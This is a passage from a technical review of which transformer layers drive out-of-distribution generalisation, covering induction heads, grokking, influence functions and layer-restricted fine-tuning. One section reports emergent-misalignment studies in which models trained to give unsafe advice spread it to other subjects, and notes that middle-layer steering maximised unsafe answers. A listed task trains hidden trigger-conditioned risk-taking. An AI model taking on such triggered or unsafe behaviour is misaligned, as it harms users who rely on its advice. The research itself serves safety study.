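| 200 | 9 | 29 | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B: none | 89 | 96 | – | – | – |
| 100 | 92 | 95 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| 150 | 86 | 61 | 3 | 35 | 32 |
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 29 | 56 | 27 |
| 250 | 51 | 51 | 38 | 45 | 7 |

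Removing 200 random heads did far less damage. Llama 2 still scored 53% on GSM8K and 78% on the symbol version, and Llama 3 scored 88% and 97%.

The most striking result came from removing 150 of Llama 3's 5,120 heads. Its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, but its accuracy on the symbol version fell by 35 points. Difficulty can't easily explain this, because the symbol questions were easier for the intact model. (Song and colleagues had built the templates from questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly.) Chance is also unlikely to explain it with 100 questions in each set, although the symbol questions come from only 12 templates and so are less varied than that number suggests.

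Llama 2 doesn't show the same pattern. With 100 heads removed, it lost slightly more accuracy on ordinary questions, and the gap is wider as a share of its original accuracy (64% against 39%). Even in Llama 3, most of the contrast disappears at 250 heads. The test also favours induction heads, because the model has to copy strings such as "@%" from the question into each step of the solution. The result may not extend to unfamiliar inputs that require little copying.

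It also doesn't single out the middle layers, because Song and colleagues identified the heads by what they do, and the heads' depth varies a good deal between models. The next table gives the layers, numbered from zero, of the heads they selected for the bridge experiments, up to ten of each type.

| Model | Number of layers | Induction heads | Previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 5–9 | 1–9 |
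| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 13–22 | 9–16 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 5 | 3 |
| Pythia 7B | 32 | 4–8 | 3–14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 6–11 | 5–15 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 12–18 | 11–17 |
| OLMo 7B | 32 | 2–27 | 1–26 |

In Falcon, all the selected induction heads are in layer 5, about a sixth of the way through the network. In OLMo, they range from near the bottom of the network to near the top. A previous-token head can help only induction heads in later layers, so some of these heads can't work together.

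### Facts that the upper layers lack

The order of the layers can also explain why a model fails on unfamiliar inputs. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts and on questions that combine two of them. For example, a model given "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth's employer is Corin" should be able to say that Corin employs Ann's mother. It has to answer without writing down "Beth" first.

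The training data included every fact on its own, but some facts never appeared in a two-step question. The ID test used new combinations of facts that had appeared in other two-step questions, and the OOD test combined facts that had not. The models learned to answer the ID questions after training far beyond the point where they had memorised their training questions, a delayed improvement known as grokking. They still failed on the OOD questions.

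The models had learned to take the two steps at different depths. The lower layers look up Ann's mother and produce "Beth", and the upper layers then look up Beth's employer. This requires the fact about Beth's employer to be stored in the weights of the upper layers. Training puts it there if the fact has served as the second step of some training question. If the fact has only appeared alone, the lower layers can answer it by themselves, and nothing in training encourages a second copy higher up. On an OOD question, the upper layers therefore receive "Beth" and "employer", but the only copy of the fact is in the lower layers, which have already run.

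The models did generalise to out-of-distribution comparisons, which don't have this problem. To decide which of two people is older, a model can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in higher ones. It needs each age only in the layers where training has already stored it.

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by making the lower and upper layers share weights, so that a fact learned at one depth was also available at the other. This improved OOD performance on the two-step questions, as expected if the explanation is correct.

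This failure is hard to fit into the view that middle layers generalise while late layers memorise. The models had a general procedure for combining facts, and it failed on OOD questions because the upper layers had not memorised enough. The problem is limited to answers in a single pass. If a model writes "Beth" before it answers, the name becomes part of the input, and the lower layers can look up her employer.

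### Different training data, same layers

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb kept the network the same and changed what it learned from. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on prompts that contain one example of a rule and the start of another. After "cat dog dog, sun hat", the rule is ABB and the answer is "hat". After "cat dog cat, sun hat", it is ABA and the answer is "sun". (The actual prompts used arbitrary tokens without commas.)

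When tokens had fixed roles in training and the test reversed them, the models' success depended on vocabulary size. To find out why, Li and Webb tested whether a model uses a representation of the rule that is independent of the tokens. They took the hidden state at the third token, where ABA and ABB first differ, subtracted the average state for one rule and added the average state for the other. They counted a prompt as flipped if the model then answered according to the other rule. They measured the share of prompts that flipped when accuracy on new prompts of the familiar kind first reached 95%.

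| Vocabulary size | Number of rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The models with 100 tokens and two rules answered ordinary prompts correctly, so ID accuracy would not have revealed the difference. They had learned another solution, which Li and Webb attribute to simple token statistics. A rough calculation suggests why this is easier with a small vocabulary. 100 tokens form 9,900 ordered pairs, so each pair began about 200 of the 2 million training prompts. 10,000 tokens form about 100 million pairs, nearly all of which never began a training prompt, so what the model learned about particular pairs would be of little use.

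The small-vocabulary solution did not last when Li and Webb kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The flip rate rose sharply even with 50 or 100 tokens. More diverse data seem to make the general solution appear sooner, at least on this task.

Song and colleagues found a similar effect in their copying experiment when they limited the number of different segments that could repeat. With fewer than about 740 segments, the two-layer model did not learn to copy OOD sequences within 20,000 steps. With few enough segments, it memorised them instead and did well on ID sequences.

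Li and Webb also traced the recognition of the rule to three heads in layer 1 by copying the outputs of attention heads from one prompt to another. They then used linear probes at the final position, where the model produces its answer. Probes in layers 0 to 4 could identify which query token played A and which played B, and probes in layers 7 to 11 could identify which of the two was the right answer. In this small model, recognising the rule therefore happens close to the input, and applying it happens gradually through the middle layers.

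This arrangement may not carry over to large models. The small models developed only one type of head, which converts tokens into abstract roles. In pretrained language models, Yang and colleagues had earlier found this type and two others, one that continues the pattern of roles and one that converts the next role back into a token.

Attention turned out to be unnecessary. Li and Webb trained a plain network with four hidden layers and no attention, giving it all the prompt tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 10,000, its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, and its accuracy on reversed roles was perfect however strongly training had tied tokens to roles. With a vocabulary of 100, its accuracy on reversed roles fell as those ties became stronger. Performance therefore depends on vocabulary size both in the twelve-layer transformer and in this shallower network without attention.

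This is a problem for any explanation of OOD generalisation by layer alone. The transformers with small and large vocabularies had the same layers, so such an explanation would predict the same behaviour from both. The location of a computation can still explain how a trained model applies a rule, or why it can't combine two facts it knows. But whether the model learns the general rule also depends on its training data and how long it trains.

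## Which layers training must change for behaviour to generalise

Training on a text may change the weights in some layers more than others. Researchers have studied this by estimating how much each text influences an answer through each layer. They have also trained only a few layers at a time and tested the resulting models on unfamiliar inputs. Both approaches provide evidence on whether the changes that generalise occur in the middle layers.

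### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if its training data contained one more copy of a particular text. Retraining a large model for every text would cost far too much, so the estimate uses the finished model's gradients. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They began with a prompt and a completion, such as "Inflation is often measured using" and "the Consumer Price Index", and let f be the log-probability of the completion. The influence of a training text z is then

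influence(z) ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss on z fastest, so training on z moves the weights roughly the other way. G describes how much moving the weights in each direction would change the model's predictions, and λ is a constant that limits the size of the estimated change in the weights. Multiplying by ∇f turns the change in the weights into a change in the completion's log-probability.

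Grosse and colleagues made the calculation tractable by approximating G as though the layers were independent. The influence is then a sum of one term per layer, each estimating how much the text affects the answer through that layer's weights.

Influence was spread almost evenly across the layers when averaged over the 500 most influential texts for each of 50 queries. It was less even for individual queries. Influence was mostly in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and mostly in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation.

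They also recalculated the influence of 10,000 texts using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. The top texts for the middle third tended to have the most abstract connection to the query. For the inflation query, the top texts for the lower and upper thirds both contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index", while the top text for the middle third discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and other economic indicators without using that phrase. Grosse and colleagues nonetheless concluded that all layers contribute to generalisation in distinctive ways.

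This is suggestive, because an answer to an unfamiliar question can't depend on a training text with the same wording. But the queries were not chosen to be OOD, and the judgement that some texts are more abstractly related comes from reading them. The calculation also holds the attention weights fixed, so it can't measure how training on a text changes the attention heads.

The estimate is also valid only close to the finished weights. Earlier work had found that influence functions poorly predict what happens when a network is retrained. Grosse and colleagues therefore use them only to estimate how the model would change if it could fit the extra text but had to keep its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. They expect the method to miss the formation of complex circuits, such as those that copy text using induction heads.

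### Retraining one block of an image classifier

A more direct approach is to retrain one part of the network and freeze the rest. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on one set of pictures, then retrained a single block on a small labelled set from a shifted distribution. The best block to retrain depended on the kind of shift.

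| Shift | Best part to retrain | Accuracy, all layers retrained (%) | Accuracy, best part only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and other corruptions (CIFAR-10) | First block | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| Same classes, different members (Entity-30) | Middle block | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Labels reversed (CIFAR-Flip) | Last layer | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Misleading background (Waterbirds) | Last layer | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| Misleading attribute (CelebA) | Last layer | 82.2 | 86.2 |

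In Entity-30, for example, the class "vegetables" contains different vegetables before and after the shift. CIFAR-Flip swaps class 0 with class 9, class 1 with class 8 and so on, and the last layer can correct this by rearranging its outputs.

A two-layer network shows why it matters which layer training changes. Let its output be vᵀφ(Bx), where B is the first layer, v is the last, and φ sets negative values to zero. If a corruption replaces x with Ax and A is invertible, changing the first layer to BA⁻¹ gives BA⁻¹Ax = Bx, which undoes the corruption exactly. Changing only v may not undo it, because φ may already have removed necessary information. If the shift instead reverses the sign of every correct answer, changing v to −v solves the problem. Changing only B may not, because the output can never be negative if every entry of v is positive.

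Lee and colleagues also damaged one block at a time by adding noise to its weights. Later layers could not repair damage to the first block. Retraining the last layer reached only 33.7% accuracy, while retraining the first block restored it to 92.5%. At least one earlier block could compensate for damage to the last layer, since retraining either the last layer or the block below it gave about 92%.

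The misleading-attribute results largely agree with Uselis and Oh's, despite the large gains that Uselis and Oh obtained from earlier layers on CelebA. Those gains came from probes trained on the original, biased data, whereas Lee and colleagues used labelled examples from the new distribution. With plenty of such examples, the earlier layers lost most of their advantage in Uselis and Oh's tests too.

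A probe on an early layer discards all the later layers, whereas surgical fine-tuning of an early block keeps them and changes their input.

Two tests with a vision transformer gave similarly varied results. On medical images from different hospitals, retraining only the initial embedding layer gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for the whole network. On satellite images from different regions and years, retraining the last three layers did best, with 44.9% compared with 39.8% for the first three and 38.9% for the whole network. These results show no general advantage for the middle layers. However, the experiments identify which layers to retrain when labelled examples of a shift are available, while the claim about language models concerns inputs the model has not been trained to handle in this way.

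### Training a single layer of a language model

Some fine-tuned language models generalise a surprisingly long way from their training data. In out-of-context reasoning, a model learns something that its training examples only imply, and then uses it to answer a different kind of question. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied four such tasks in Gemma 3 12B:

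- The model learned to choose the riskier of two options (or always the safer one) without being told what the options had in common, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk.
- It learned the outputs of a function with a meaningless codename, and then had to describe the function in words and code.
- It learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and then had to name the city and answer questions about it.
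- It learned to take risks only when a trigger was present, and then had to report that it had such a trigger.

Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, to adapt either all layers or just one, and repeated the single-layer experiment at many depths.

| Task | Best single layer | Other single layers that worked | Training all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | 22 | About 20–30 | About as good |
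| Function 3x + 2 | 2 | Early to middle layers | Almost no generalisation |
| City (Tokyo) | 15 | 14–16, to some extent | Almost no generalisation |
| Reporting a trigger | None | None | Poor |

Layer 22 is near the middle of the network, and layer 2 is almost at the bottom. The difference may be because the model has to connect a codename with a function before later layers can use the information they store about that function. Changing the codename's hidden state after those layers have run would be too late. An attitude to risk may not need such early processing, since the model can apply it when it chooses its answer.

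All-layer training failed even though it could have changed the successful layer too. Wang and colleagues think single-layer training probably avoids overfitting. However, the all-layer version adapted three matrices in each feedforward part and the single-layer version adapted only one, so the advantage may come partly from having fewer weights to train.

In the first three tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the vectors the trained layer added to the hidden states lay along almost the same line whether the input was a training example or an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They then replaced LoRA with a single trained steering vector, a fixed vector added to the hidden states, and this worked about as well.

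A fixed vector can't contain a procedure for describing risk or writing code. Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already represents the relevant concept and has circuits that use it, and that fine-tuning only moves the hidden states towards that representation. On this account, much of what generalises comes from pretraining and is stored in layers that fine-tuning never changed.

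### Sufficient and necessary layers

If training only layer 22 produces the new behaviour, changing layer 22 is sufficient. Changing it is necessary only if the behaviour fails to appear when layer 22 is frozen and the other layers are trained. In Wang and colleagues' risk experiment, training any one of several layers between 20 and 30 was sufficient, so none of these layers can be necessary. If layer 22 were frozen, changing layer 24 could still produce the behaviour.

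The residual stream makes such alternatives likely, since later layers can receive much the same signal from layer 20 as from layer 22. Even when only one layer suffices alone, a combination of others might produce the same result.

### Which layers spread a behaviour furthest

Emergent misalignment is an example of broad generalisation in which training a model to give bad advice on one subject makes it behave badly on others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) cite work by Turner and colleagues (2025) as evidence that changing a small part of the weights can cause broad misalignment. Using data from that work, they compared such changes at different depths by training three consecutive layers at a time in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

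The models learned to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. Another language model then judged how often they gave unsafe advice on those subjects and on others, such as cooking and cybersecurity. In ordinary fine-tuning of all layers, the two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(OOD rate) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(ID rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. For a given pair of subjects, models of different sizes and families fell roughly on the same line. Changing the learning rate or training time mainly moved a model along that line.

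The slope β measures how much the OOD rate rises as the ID rate rises, so early-layer and late-layer training can be compared at the same level of ID learning.

For models trained on medicine and tested on home repairs, β was 0.63 when only the bottom three layers could change and 0.37 when only the top three could. The next table uses an invented α of −0.5 in both cases to show what this difference would mean.

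| ID rate | OOD rate, bottom layers | OOD rate, top layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 95% | 70% | 54% |

A lower slope reduces the spread only above the point where the lines cross, so Mukherjee and colleagues limit their claim about reduced spread to models that have learned the behaviour well.

Training the top layers gave a lower slope than training the bottom ones in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. The slope generally fell as the trained layers moved up the model, with no peak in the middle. For OLMo 3 7B, trained on medicine and tested on extreme sports, the slope β was 1.15 for the bottom layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the top layers. The five models included Falcon Mamba, so the pattern doesn't depend on attention.

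This is good evidence that the choice of trained layers affects OOD behaviour, but it favours early layers over middle ones. The effect also depends on the behaviour. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to flatter users excessively, changing the bottom layers gave almost the same results as changing the top layers, and the flattery was about as common on new subjects as on familiar ones. Neither experiment required the models to solve a harder problem. Applying a rule correctly to new symbols may require changes to different layers than spreading a habit to new subjects does.

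When Mukherjee and colleagues added steering vectors to Qwen2.5 14B without changing its weights, steering at a middle layer produced the most unsafe answers, while steering at early or late layers often produced few. But middle-layer steering had this effect on familiar subjects too, and the OOD slope did not fall with depth as it had in training. Perhaps the middle layers represent unsafe advice in a form that is easy to manipulate, while changes to early layers affect how the model processes every subject.

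### Tests without a matched comparison

Other studies have restricted training to part of a language model, but most tested the results on ordinary benchmarks. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% on the GSM8K mathematics problems when a middle segment was trained, compared with 28% when LoRA was applied to all layers. Training only the bottom or top fifth gave worse results. *DiaBlo* (2025) trained different blocks of eight layers in Llama 3 8B. GSM8K accuracy was 60.7% for the first block, 58.9% for the second, 40.5% for the third and 31.6% for the last.

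Both studies found that the top layers are a poor choice for learning mathematics, but their findings on the bottom layers differ. The studies used different models, methods and layer segments, and neither compared models that did equally well on familiar questions.

Training late layers is enough when the change needed is in the output. *LinguaMap* (2026) trained models to answer in the requested language. Before training, Qwen3 32B did so for only 6–11% of prompts that mixed languages. Training only late layers, with 3–5% of the parameters, worked almost as well as training the whole model and preserved similarities between languages in the middle layers. Similarly, a new last layer could correct shifts in image labels.

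*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) left more of the network free to change but controlled one layer's hidden states. It used small Pythia models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed, and fine-tuned them on facts about invented people, cities and countries. The OOD questions required models to combine two facts about people for whom they had seen no such combination. A model from a weak seed answered 22.2% of these questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping its layer-10 states close to its own earlier ones raised this to 25.6%, and pulling them gently towards those of a model from a stronger seed raised it to 40.3%.

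The same treatment at shallow layers did worse than the control, and at layer 16 it added little. A representation from pretraining can therefore affect how well fine-tuning generalises, depending on its depth. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning must change the layer where the treatment succeeded, since the treatment worked by giving the model a better representation there.

### Freezing low and middle layers

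Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, froze layers during training to test whether those layers needed to change. Their model was a 22-layer French encoder, which reads text in both directions and normally learns by filling in masked words. They adapted it to biomedical text by temporarily training it to predict the next token, then returning to masked words. This detour gave an average score of 61.6% on eight biomedical tasks, compared with 58.9% for an encoder trained on masked words throughout.

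| Layers frozen during the detour | Score (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | – |
| Low (0–7) | 59.3 | 2.3 |
| Middle (8–14) | 61.2 | 0.4 |

Freezing the low layers removed most of the 2.7-point gain, while freezing the middle layers left most of it intact, so most of the gain required changes to the low layers but not the middle ones. Freezing the late layers was not tested.

All the freezing experiments used the detour, so they don't show whether freezing the low layers would also have hurt ordinary masked-word training. The result is a counterexample to the idea that useful adaptation must take place in the middle layers, but it doesn't directly measure generalisation to a new distribution, because the encoder trained on biomedical text before the evaluation and was then fine-tuned for each task.

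Copying layers between the encoders after training gave a different result from freezing them. On one task with a 7.1-point gap, Touchent and de la Clergerie copied groups of layers from the detour encoder into the other encoder and trained a linear probe on its output. Copying the middle layers recovered 35% of the gap, while copying the low or late layers made performance slightly worse. This is compatible with the freezing result, because changes in the low layers during training may cause the middle layers to develop differently, and copied low layers no longer fit the layers above them.

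### How far one OOD test can be trusted

The results of even a well-controlled training experiment may depend on the choice of OOD test. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using one data set for training and seven others as OOD tests. After training on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 96.1% on familiar examples, 86.0% on one OOD set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

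They wanted to know whether a model that does unusually well on one OOD set also does unusually well on another. Comparing raw scores would be misleading, because a model that learns the task better tends to improve everywhere. At several points during fine-tuning, they therefore calculated

e = OOD score − OOD score predicted from the ID score

and correlated the values of e for each pair of OOD sets. The correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. For the same pair of sets it could change sign from one model to another, and it showed no consistent trend with model size.

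Some of this irregularity may be noise. The main experiments used only 128 training examples and three runs per model, and OPT stayed close to chance on two of the OOD sets. When a model performs near chance throughout, small changes in e mean very little. But the variation also appears in the final results. After training on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 76.8% on one OOD set, compared with 60.7% for OLMo 2 32B, but only 49.7% on another, compared with 69.6%.

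Boglioni and colleagues did not compare layers, but the same problem could affect studies that do, because a layer that looks best on one OOD set may not be best on another. Mukherjee and colleagues' finding about unsafe advice is less vulnerable to this problem, because the slope was lower for the top layers in all ten pairs of subjects. By contrast, the best layer in Wang and colleagues' study changed from 22 to 2 when the task changed.
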